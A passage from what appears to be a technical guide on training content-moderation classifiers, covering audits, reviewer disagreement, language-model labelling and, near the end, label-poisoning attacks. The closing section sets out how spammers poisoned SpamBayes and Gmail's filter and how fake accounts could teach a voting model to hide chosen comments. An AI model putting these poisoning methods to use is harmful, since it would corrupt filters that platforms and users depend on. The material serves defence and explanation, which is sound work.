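Reader reports are the usual way to find missed violations, but they depend on who sees a post, recognises the problem and thinks reporting is worth the trouble. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged content, most of them from marginalised groups. Interviewees felt that flagging helped keep shared spaces clean, but they described the effort of fitting a complaint into the platform's categories and worried about their privacy. They also had little idea what happened after they flagged something. YouTube, for example, thanked users for a report but never told them the outcome.

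Users' ideas of what deserves a flag also differ from the platform's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which players of online games reported teammates they blamed for losing, and fans of Chinese celebrities organised mass reports of critical posts. The University of Michigan's *WiseDex Phase 2 Proposal*, a plan for detecting misinformation, warns that users may flag selectively and strategically. It adds that platforms can't compensate by setting their models to catch nearly everything, because the false positives would overwhelm the reviewers.

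Suppose readers of the forum report 20% of the missed posts in the main language but only 4% of those in the dialect, which fewer people can read. They also report one acceptable post in a thousand. Moderators receive about 1,300 reports, of which 328 are real misses. Only 18 of those, about one in twenty, are in the dialect, although it accounts for 450 of the 2,000 missed posts, or more than a fifth. Engineers who train on these reports will improve the model mostly on the main language, where it was already better.

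Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes vandalism, shows a sensible way to use reports without relying on them for measurement. Editors can report edits they think the bot wrongly undid, and volunteers then review the reports. Wikipedia's list of report statuses for the bot includes "invalid" and "bug". A reviewer may conclude that the bot was right, so a complaint does not automatically become a training label. A reviewed edit can enter the bot's dataset as constructive or as vandalism, or stay out of it.

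One of the bot's developers explained in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that its stated false positive rate of 0.25% came from a trial on random edits that people had checked. He wrote that the number of reported false positives had "no bearing" on this rate. A page that made reporting easier, for example, could double the number of reports even if the bot got no worse.

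### A random audit

A random audit is the only one of these methods that gives every post a known chance of review, including posts that neither the classifier nor any reader flagged. A moderator who reads 5,000 random unflagged posts, which takes a little over eight hours at ten a minute, should find about ten violations. Each audited post represents about 197 unflagged posts, so ten violations imply roughly 2,000 in the month. Chance could easily have produced five or eighteen instead, so the monthly total could be anywhere between about 950 and 3,600.

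That range is wide, but without the audit the operator could be wrong by far more. Suppose moderators also review every flagged post and confirm 8,000 violations. Pooling all the reviewed posts gives the operator 8,010 known violations, of which the classifier missed ten, for an apparent miss rate of 0.1%. Counting each audited miss as 197 raises the estimate to 1,970 misses out of 9,970 violations, or about 20%, which is correct.

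*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting in a Pinterest system that looks for low-quality content. The system records whether each label came from an ordinary review or an audit, and the probability that the audit would pick that item. The weight is one divided by that probability. An operator who doesn't record the probability at the time may be unable to reconstruct it later, especially after several changes to the audit.

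A general audit is still a poor way to find a pattern. About two of the ten misses would be in the dialect, which is too few to conclude much from. If one post in twenty is in the dialect, an audit of 5,000 unflagged dialect posts would find about 45 misses in the same eight hours.

| Source | Posts read | Wrong flags found | Missed posts found | Missed posts in the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
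| Appeals | 655 | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| Readers' reports | 1,313 | 0 | 328 | 18 |
| Audit of unflagged posts | 5,000 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Audit of unflagged dialect posts | 5,000 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The dialect audit works only if the operator already suspects a problem with the dialect and can pick out posts written in it. It doesn't cover sarcasm, song lyrics or any other slice. All four rows also depend on the reviewer judging each post correctly, which reviewers don't always do.

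### Cases near the threshold

Engineers often prefer to review the posts that are hardest for the model to classify, a strategy called active learning. If the forum acts on scores above 0.5, reviewers might read posts that scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Labels on these posts are useful because a small change to the model can alter the decision. Labelling an obvious advertisement for fake watches probably wouldn't improve the model.

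TikTok's labelling system applies the idea on a large scale. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, describe a system that labels about 200,000 videos a day. These labels train the smaller models that police the platform and help to measure how common each problem is. They do not directly cause a removal. For kinds of content with clear rules, the routing works as follows:

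1. A model estimates the probability that a video breaks the rule.
2. If the probability is above an upper limit or below a lower one, the system accepts the model's label.
3. If it lies between the limits, a person labels the video too.
4. If the person and the model disagree, a second person decides.

For more subjective content, such as sexually suggestive videos, two people used to label every video, and a third broke ties. The model now replaces one of the first two people.

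The engineers choose the limits so that the model labels as many videos as possible while overall quality stays at least as good as with human labels alone. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content and by 85% for inappropriate promotions. Because the quality requirement applies to the average, labels for a subset of videos can still get worse.

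The rule also directs human review away from the model's confident errors. The model works from still frames and text, and its known failures include missing fast movements that fall between frames and violations that are only in the soundtrack. If a video looks harmless but its soundtrack contains a violation, the model may well give it a very low probability of being a violation. The system would then accept the label "acceptable" without a human check and could use it to train the models that moderate the platform.

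TikTok has two safeguards against this. Quality reviewers check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as human labels, and corrections made on appeal go back into training. The sample matters more, because it can catch errors in both directions. Chen and colleagues also compared errors across the five largest language groups in their test set for sexually suggestive content. In the weakest group, the model wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos, compared with 8.6% overall. They say they must do a broader audit before they let the model label a larger share on its own, which seems right.

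### Looking for disagreement

Another approach is to review items on which two sources of judgment conflict. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Wikipedia's damage model, using 35.6 million edits from 2019. It shows editors "unexpected reverts", which the model classified as fine but other editors undid, and "unexpected consensus", which the model classified as damaging but nobody undid within a year. Editors can narrow the search, for example to newcomers' edits or to articles on one subject, and then label edits one at a time to see whether the model's mistakes form a pattern.

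The tool's designers write that most feedback on these models starts when someone notices a single bad prediction while doing something else, a habit they know from their own editing and built the tool to address. Reviewing conflicts finds both kinds of error much more efficiently than random sampling, and when someone complains about one prediction, the filters help editors count similar cases.

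However, the two sources are not independent. Levonian and colleagues note that the model's scores affect which edits people undo, because patrollers see highlighted edits first. An edit that the model wrongly passes gets less attention, so it is less likely to become an unexpected revert. An edit that survived for a year may have lasted because readers approved of it or because nobody read it, so the method can't find damage that the model and the community both missed.

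The operator can also compare two models instead of a model and a community. This finds conflicts without a human having to act first, but models that learned from the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. TikTok's engineers decided against replacing the human tie-breakers with more models because a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first.

### Paying people to find confident errors

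*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) explains why active learning can't solve this problem. Active learning selects examples the model is uncertain about, so it misses unknown unknowns, which the model gets wrong with high confidence. In the paper's illustration, these are pictures of white dogs. Such errors can arise when the training pictures don't resemble the ones the model has to classify in use.

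People can guess where such gaps might be. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg and colleagues made this search a game in which crowd workers looked for web pages that would fool a hate-speech classifier. A player can think of a way people express hatred without the usual words, then search for examples and submit them, rather than reading pages at random. On the forum, a dialect speaker could do this in an afternoon by collecting insults that an outsider would take for compliments.

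A program can also direct the search. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes an algorithm that divides the content into groups, asks a person to label a few items from each, and then asks for more labels in groups where the classifier has made confident errors. This needs less imagination from the person, but it works well only if those errors are concentrated in some of the groups.

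An operator that pays a flat fee for each error would probably draw reviewers to borderline posts, where mistakes are easiest to find. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* identifies a similar fault in an earlier scoring rule, which gave a search credit for finding errors close to many of the model's confident predictions. A search that simply took the model's least certain predictions did well under that rule. The operator would do better to pay only for errors the model made with confidence, and to pay more for the first error of a new kind than for later ones of the same kind.

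Even with a well-designed search, the operator can't learn how common an error is. If players find 100 abusive posts that the classifier passed, there might be 100 such posts a month or 1,000. Players also search only where they think to look, and they may submit examples so contrived that no real member would write them. Once the search has identified a kind of error, the operator can audit posts of that kind to find out how much the error matters.

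### Rechecking an old label or buying a new one

The operator can also have a moderator review posts that already have labels. Suppose the forum's classifier learned from 20,000 labelled posts, 1,000 of them wrongly labelled, and the moderator has time to review 1,000 posts. Rechecking labelled posts at random would correct about 50 labels. Labelling 1,000 new posts instead would enlarge the training set by 5%, but would also add about 50 wrong labels if the moderator makes mistakes as often as the earlier labellers did.

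Rechecking labels is much more worthwhile if the operator can guess which ones are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images other researchers had since relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 standard classifiers disagreed with the original label. Even a single older classifier helped. It disagreed with the label on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong.

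Most of the remaining images in the group of 1,892 had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the models could name, which is what a researcher looking for hard cases would want. An engineer who assumes that the images every model got wrong reveal a blind spot, and trains the next model to match their labels, would mostly be teaching it mistakes.

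If the same held for the forum, a moderator who rechecked the 1,000 labels that its models most strongly contradicted might correct several hundred instead of 50. The models would have to classify posts they had not trained on, since a model can memorise a wrong label and then reproduce it. Photographs of objects are also easier to label than insults, so the moderator would probably find more disputes about the rule and fewer plain errors.

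This method has a serious weakness for delegated relabelling because it flags labels that contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data. Models that learned the original labellers' misreading of the dialect will predict the same wrong labels, and the labels the method flags may be the few that a dialect speaker got right. A moderator who can't read the dialect would then replace those labels with wrong ones, removing the best evidence in the set.

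Whether to recheck old labels or collect new ones depends on why the model errs. If the training set has plenty of posts from a slice but the wrong people labelled them, a competent delegate should recheck those labels. If it has hardly any posts from the slice, the operator needs new labels. More labels of the usual kind may bring only modest gains. For one of TikTok's labelling models, a fivefold increase in training data raised recall from 55% to 63%, with precision held at 50%.

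### How repeated rounds narrow the evidence

Operators update classifiers repeatedly, and each update affects which posts reviewers see next. In the first month, the forum's classifier flags 300 dialect posts, of which 50 are violations. Moderators review every flag, and engineers retrain the classifier on the results. Because most of the flagged dialect posts were acceptable, the retrained classifier flags only 70 in the second month, of which 20 are violations. In the third month it flags 15, of which 5 are violations.

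These numbers are invented, but the process is plausible. Like the crude fix for quotation marks, it would look like success because wrong flags on dialect posts fall from 250 to 10, even though recall on the dialect falls from 10% to 1%. Reviewers now see so few dialect posts that they have almost no chance of noticing the drop in recall, and the next training set will contain even less evidence of abuse in the dialect.

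Improving a classifier can reduce the supply of human labels, as happened at Pinterest. Its simple models settle the easy cases, and a larger model that reads images and text scores the rest. Items that score below a threshold pass without review unless an audit selects them, and the others go to a person. When this larger model replaced the previous one, the share of difficult items that passed rose from 20% to 42%, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Reviewers had less work, but they no longer routinely saw about a fifth of the difficult items. Only the audits could show whether the new model was passing the right ones. Finding the simple models' mistakes would need a separate audit, because the items they settle never reach the larger model.

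Gao and colleagues then used six months of past data to test ways of choosing what to retrain on. Each month they trained on 50,000 items and tested the new model on the following month. They measured what share of the low-quality items fell in the lowest-scoring half of the content, where they would pass without review.

| Training items | Low-quality items in the lowest-scoring half |
|---|---|
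| None (model left unchanged) | 21.7% |
| Random selection meant to represent normal traffic | 17.7% |
| Controlled mixture | 13.3% |

The mixture combined representative items with uncertain and recent ones. The system rejected any batch in which the share of low-quality items, or the spread of scores, differed too much from normal traffic. In a separate test on the last month, Gao and colleagues trained the model mainly on its known errors, as an operator does when it retrains on successful complaints. The share of low-quality items in the lowest-scoring half rose to 72%, compared with 16% for random selection and the 50% that sorting the items by coin toss would have given.

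They attribute the collapse to overfitting on an unrepresentative set of labels. Another possible cause is that every label in such a batch contradicts the old model, so training can teach the new one to reverse judgments that were mostly right. Choosing uncertain items did about as well as random selection in that test. The results come from replayed data for one kind of low-quality content, and including fewer known errors might have done less harm. They are still a strong reason not to retrain on corrections alone.

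The forum could protect itself by reserving 5,000 of its 10,000 monthly reviews for random unflagged posts. This will be hard to justify in a budget meeting, because those reviews would turn up about ten errors. Reviewing 5,000 flagged posts instead would turn up about 1,900, each a reason to make the classifier more lenient.

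## Turning reviewers' judgments into labels

Reviewers often disagree, but most classifiers train on a single label per post, so the operator needs a way to combine three or five honest opinions about the same post. The usual method is a majority vote, which works well unless reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Three reviewers who are each 85% accurate

Suppose three people review every post in a batch, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 61.4% of posts and exactly two are right on another 32.5%. The majority is therefore right on 93.9%.

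Now suppose all three reviewers misread the same 10% of posts, perhaps because those posts are sarcastic. Each reviewer is still 85% accurate overall, so each independently gets another 5% of posts wrong. The majority is always wrong on the 10% they all misread. On the other 90%, each reviewer is right 94.4% of the time and the majority is right 99.1% of the time, so the majority is right on 89.2% of all posts.

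| Reviewers | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared error on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Adding more reviewers who share the error cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The panel with the shared error also looks more reliable, because its three members all agree on 86% of posts, compared with 62% for the independent panel. An operator who judged labels by agreement would therefore pick the panel with the shared error, even though about 12% of its unanimous labels are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the independent panel's.

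Reviewers' independent mistakes are spread across all sorts of posts, and a classifier with plenty of training data can mostly average them out. But if reviewers share a mistake about sarcasm, they give every sarcastic post the same wrong label, and the classifier learns to do the same. If the same panel also labels the test posts, the classifier will score well on sarcasm, and the test won't show the operator the mistake.

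### Weighting reviewers by estimated accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much say as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each reviewer's accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers. It is still in use, for example by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hostile TikTok comments. For posts that either break a rule or don't, it works as follows:

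1. For each post, take the share of reviewers who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it breaks the rule.
2. Using these guesses, estimate how common violations are, how often each reviewer flags violating posts, and how often each flags acceptable ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each post, giving more weight to reviewers who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

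Suppose half the posts in a batch break the rule. The method estimates that Dana flags 90% of violating posts and 10% of acceptable ones, while Eli and Fay each flag 60% of violating posts and 30% of acceptable ones. If Eli and Fay flag a post and Dana does not, the odds that it breaks the rule are 1 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) × (0.6 ÷ 0.3), or 0.44, a probability of 31%. A majority vote would label the post as violating, but with the reviewers weighted this way, it is probably acceptable.

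The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and the resulting labels can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose three reviewers label 400 posts in the forum's regional dialect, of which 100 are abusive. A dialect speaker labels all 400 correctly. Two outsiders misread the same 150 acceptable posts as abusive and get the rest right. After a few rounds, the method estimates that the outsiders make no mistakes and that the dialect speaker catches only 40% of abuse. It labels 250 posts as abusive, as a majority vote would, but its estimates also give the operator a statistical reason to drop the best reviewer.

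To prevent this, the operator can use the test posts it used to choose delegates to estimate each reviewer's accuracy on the dialect. On the disputed posts, it should also give two reviewers who always make the same mistakes little more weight than one reviewer.

### Keeping the disagreement in the label

The operator can also train on the spread of opinion. If three of five reviewers flag a post, a hard label records it as 1, while a soft label records 0.6. When the classifier gives the post a probability p, the usual training penalty for a soft label of 0.6 is

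−[0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p is 0.6. Training therefore teaches the classifier to be unsure about posts that divided the reviewers, and the operator can send such posts to a person.

A soft label doesn't correct a shared error, because three reviewers who misread a post in the same way produce a unanimous 1.0. It can also hide the nature of a disagreement. A score of 0.6 might mean that everyone found the post borderline, or that two groups were certain of opposite answers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that an operator making a decision usually needs to know how many people disagree, who they are, and why they disagree.

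They also cite earlier work showing how much using a single label per comment can inflate a classifier's score. On a toxicity task, one classifier scored 0.95 on a measure of how reliably it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. When researchers accounted for the labels that the majority had outvoted, the score fell to 0.73. Whatever method the operator uses, it should store each reviewer's label, because nobody can recover the individual labels from a majority result.

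### Labels depend on who gives them

Reviewers' backgrounds and beliefs can lead them to make the same error. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) cites two 2019 studies, one of them by Sap and others, which found that toxicity detectors wrongly flagged text in African American English. To see how such errors might begin with the labellers, the 2021 team asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five contained swearing.

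People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). They and more conservative participants were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Race made less difference, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rating them 3.59. These results come from only fifteen hand-picked posts, but a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found associations in the same direction.

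An operator could therefore recruit a racially mixed panel and still get only one set of beliefs about what counts as offensive. Later work also suggests that demographics are a poor guide to how someone will label. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experts and a larger group of crowdworkers whether 225 comments from discussion sites required moderation. Age, education and similar characteristics explained little about how readily a crowdworker would say that a comment did.

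Agreement was close to chance even among the experts, with a kappa of 0.055. The experts wanted fewer than 30% of the comments moderated, while some crowdworkers wanted up to 90% moderated. A comment's label would therefore depend heavily on who reviewed it.

Reviewers probably disagreed partly because the question was broad. "Moderation" here included keeping a discussion on topic and helping people write better comments, so two reviewers could agree that a comment was harmless and still give different answers. Agreement was much higher when Majumdar and colleagues only had to judge Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe. An operator whose reviewers often disagree should try a narrower question before looking for better reviewers.

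### Decisions that moderators reverse

Many operators already have many labels in their moderation logs, but some of these are disputed too. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. They report that one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it.

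That figure counts actions, 13.5% of which belonged to disputed cases. Every disputed case has at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. But more than 80% of the comments received only one action. Nobody knows whether a second moderator would have agreed with those decisions, so an engineer should not treat them all as settled.

Some disputes have an obvious answer. One automated filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by looking for "tren", and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Cases involving a bot accounted for nearly half the actions in disputed cases, and many of those actions corrected errors like this. Other disputes required judgment, especially those involving trolling or groups arriving from elsewhere to disrupt a discussion.

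Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct one, and an engineer training on the logs might do the same. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The paper takes this as a sign that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. That may be true, but 51 days is a small gap, and senior moderators may simply have more authority. Marking disputed cases in the training data and sending a sample to a panel would be safer than assuming that whoever acted last was right.

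Giving these cases to a language model would not have settled them. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each community's rules and the comment, but not the surrounding thread. The best model's macro-F1 score was 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 where people had disagreed. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers, then averages the results. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better, but where the moderators disagreed, there was no consensus for any model to recover.

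### Choosing a jury

If reviewers will always disagree about some posts, the operator has to choose whose view the classifier follows. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to make that choice explicit:

1. The operator collects individual ratings and facts about each rater, such as gender, race and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, that person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.
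3. The operator describes a jury, for example 12 people of whom half are women and four are Black.
4. The system draws many random juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
5. The median of those averages is the verdict.

Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) puts the number of juries at 100. The jurors never read the new comment, so the verdict is a prediction of how they would have judged it.

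Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. These juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and changed 14% of the classifications. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier.

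The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters. It doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because someone would first have to decide whose judgment counts. An average error of 0.62 is also substantial on a scale where 1 already means "slightly toxic". Most raters had labelled only about 20 comments, which is little evidence of how any one of them would judge an unusual post.

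Taking the median protects the verdict if the model is wrong about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it protects less against errors that affect most of them. Given the findings on beliefs, a seat reserved for a woman or a Black juror also may not bring in the view the operator wanted. The most useful seats on the forum's jury would go to people who can read the dialect, and the operator can reserve those seats only if it recruited such people and recorded that they speak it.

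The method leaves the choice of jury entirely to the operator. The moderators in the study said they gave more seats to groups that the offensive comments targeted, which is a reasonable principle but not the only one. The software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This shows how fragile a verdict is, but an operator who disliked the verdict could also use it to find a jury that would reverse it. To guard against that, the operator should choose the jury and publish its composition before looking at the verdicts.

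### What reviewers don't see

Reviewers can also share an error because they all lack the same information. Many platform rules depend on what an author meant. Instagram, for example, may allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse. Only 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation or information about the author, and 20 mentioned intent.

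Context can change labels a great deal. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares two sets of human labels for about 9,900 replies to news comments. Raters who read each reply alone called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the comment it answered called 1.2% toxic. Different people did the two rounds, which may explain part of the gap. Still, if context accounts for even half of it, labelling replies without context would add hundreds of false positives to the training data.

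Wang and colleagues warn that giving reviewers more context raises privacy concerns, tires them, and can reduce agreement, because people interpret the same conversation differently. But agreement doesn't make the labels better if reviewers agree only because none of them saw the conversation. The forum could show the parent comment first and let reviewers open the rest of the thread. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option, so that guesses don't enter the training data as judgments.

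### The pull of the model's own suggestion

If reviewers can see the classifier's score, some will follow it, and their labels will repeat the errors they were supposed to correct.

Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the posts in a batch. Three independent reviewers are each 85% accurate, but each accepts the classifier's suggestion on a random fifth of posts. The accuracy of the majority label rises from 93.9% to 96.0% on posts the classifier got right, but falls to 75.8% on posts it got wrong. Overall accuracy is 94.0%, almost the same as without the suggestions, so the overall figure would not show that the labels had become much worse on the posts that most needed correcting.

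Suggestions from a model can also help reviewers. In *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave Google's video reviewers "hints", which were parts of a video that a model had flagged as possible policy violations. When they replaced graphs of the model's scores with marked segments that reviewers could accept or reject, precision rose by about 10% and recall by about 6% in relative terms, measured against the decisions of more experienced reviewers. On videos with hints, disagreement between reviewers fell by 32%.

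Deodhar and colleagues recognise that reviewers might rely too much on the hints, but report little evidence of it. Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% minimum precision the engineers had set, and 56% of the violating segments they submitted did not overlap with any hint.

These signs are encouraging but not conclusive. Reviewers could accept the right proportion of hints and still accept the wrong ones. Disagreement could also fall because two people who see the same hint tend to agree, whether or not it is correct. If the experienced reviewers also saw the hints, the reference answers might share some of the bias.

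The operator can test whether the classifier's suggestion influences reviewers by hiding it on a random share of posts and comparing the labels, especially where the classifier is wrong. It makes sense to record a reviewer's judgment before showing the score. This is somewhat slower, but a correction that depends on the score is not much use for finding the classifier's mistakes.

### Language models as labellers

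Language models are now cheap enough to label an entire dataset. Hakimi and colleagues tested whether these models could replace human labellers in training a classifier for hostility towards immigrants. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties, and used a model to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. Several of them labelled each of the 1,200 comments reserved for tuning and testing, and one labelled each of the 3,800 used for training.

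The crowdworkers often disagreed when asked a single broad question in an early trial, so the researchers asked two narrower ones: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. They asked the language models the same two questions. The table gives results for one of the four small classifiers they trained.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
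|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

With the larger set of labels, GPT-5.2's labels worked better than the crowdworkers' for three of the four classifiers and worse for the fourth. Labels from an open model, Qwen3.5, did about as well as human ones. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since each human training label came from one crowdworker, with no vote to correct mistakes. But collecting three votes per comment would have tripled the cost of human labelling, which was already about ten times that of model labelling.

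GPT-5.2 made a serious error on comments about border control, labelling them hostile 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did. Every version the researchers tried overused the label on this topic, by 45 to 63 points. This barely changed the overall score because few comments were about border control. A platform that trained on these labels could suppress ordinary arguments about border policy while its main measure of quality improved.

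The wording of the task also affected the labels. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 one broad question, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. When they asked two questions, it labelled 34% as hostile, almost the same as the crowdworkers' rate. The two-question version therefore corrected one shared error, but the border-control gap remained under both versions.

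Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, between 2% and 14% of errors were made with confidence above 90%. With GPT-5.2's labels the range was 11% to 30%, and with Qwen3.5's it was 21% to 39%. An operator that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

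Yue compared seven language models with crowd labels on news comments and found another shared error. All seven flagged too many comments that addressed someone as "you". Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or its variants, and 51% of those that used them four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

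To check that the word "you" itself caused Haiku's false positives, Yue replaced it with third-person words in about 24,000 comments. The share of non-toxic comments in the sample that Haiku flagged fell from 18.8% to 15.8%. People use "you" more often deep in a conversation, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Replacing "you" removed two-thirds of that false trend. Showing Haiku the parent comment strengthened the trend, even though human raters who saw the parent comment called fewer replies toxic.

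Measuring agreement with people did not show which model had the problem. When Yue set two models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's labels still showed the false rise, while Gemma's showed a fall like the crowd's.

Before training on a language model's labels, the operator should compare them with human labels topic by topic. A panel of several models would not fix the over-flagging of "you", because most of them would do it too.

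A modest number of human labels can correct a model's overall count. Suppose a model flags 22% of all comments as toxic, and people label a random 1,000 of them. If the model flagged 220 of that sample and people flagged 76, the operator can subtract the difference of 14.4 percentage points and estimate the true rate at 7.6%. Yue's system does this more efficiently by using the model's scores to choose which comments people label. The correction improves the estimate of how much toxicity there is, but the wrong labels stay in the training data until someone finds and replaces them.

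## Detecting and limiting manipulated labels

Reviewers who misread a dialect or follow a model's suggestion make honest mistakes, but other people give wrong labels on purpose. Label poisoning means supplying false labels or chosen examples to change what a classifier learns. An operator that lets outsiders relabel content gives them an opportunity to do this.

A spammer wants the classifier to accept bad content, which means more false negatives, while a business rival or political opponent wants it to remove good content, which means more false positives. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter about spam filters, calls the spammer's attack an integrity attack and the rival's an availability attack.

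Appeals can expose an availability attack, but an integrity attack may only show up in a random audit.

### Attacks on spam filters

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them shifted the filter, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison labels, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

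He also gives examples of people using feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app store rankings. Hackaday (2024), a smaller site for electronics hobbyists, described an attack in which someone used different internet addresses to repeatedly report the same comments, which had broken no rule. The reports sent the comments back to moderation, where readers couldn't see them.

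The best-known experiment is on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam full of words common in ordinary mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate messages that contain them.

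With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that point most people would be better off without the filter. But the attacker's share of the text was far greater than its share of the messages. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages combined.

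The attacker's messages were spam, so all the labels in this attack were correct, and a careful reviewer would have confirmed them. An operator that checks only label accuracy can therefore miss poisoning that works through the choice of examples.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack on a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of its words and sent spam containing them. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. The test used only 20 targets, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

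One of their defences trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if it causes too many extra errors. In a small trial, this caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the harm fell on a future message that was not in the mail used for checking. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. This protected legitimate mail but left almost all spam in the "unsure" category.

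Justin Mason (2008) replied to the paper on the SpamBayes mailing list in a post titled *interesting paper*. He pointed out that researchers had described a very similar attack four years earlier and that he had not seen spammers use it since. He suggested limiting how many words the filter could learn from one message. His scepticism was reasonable in 2008, but the Gmail attempts show that spammers later took up poisoning, using the simpler method of mass false reports.

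### Fake accounts that teach a voting pattern

In virtual moderation, a model uses members' votes to predict a trusted moderator's decisions. Dai pointed out a subtler attack on this system soon after Christiano published the idea. An attacker sets up several fake accounts and has them vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The model learns that this pattern predicts hiding. When the accounts later vote the same way on a comment the attacker dislikes, the model hides that comment too.

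Suppose the moderator has reviewed 20 comments with the pattern and hidden them all. The accounts then use the pattern on five good comments, and the moderator happens to review and restore all five. The moderator has still hidden 20 of the 25 comments with the pattern, so a model with no other evidence would give the next one an 80% chance of being hidden.

Christiano answered with a regret bound, a result from learning theory. Under this bound, a suitable algorithm makes almost as few errors over any fixed series of comments as the best predictor in a chosen class. If that class includes a predictor that ignores every fake account, the fake votes cannot do much harm on average. He accepted that attackers who write comments as well as vote can make the comments harder to judge. But he argued that someone who can post unlimited spam can already do unlimited damage, so the attack does not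 make the worst case worse. It does give people a new reason to post spam that is hard to detect.

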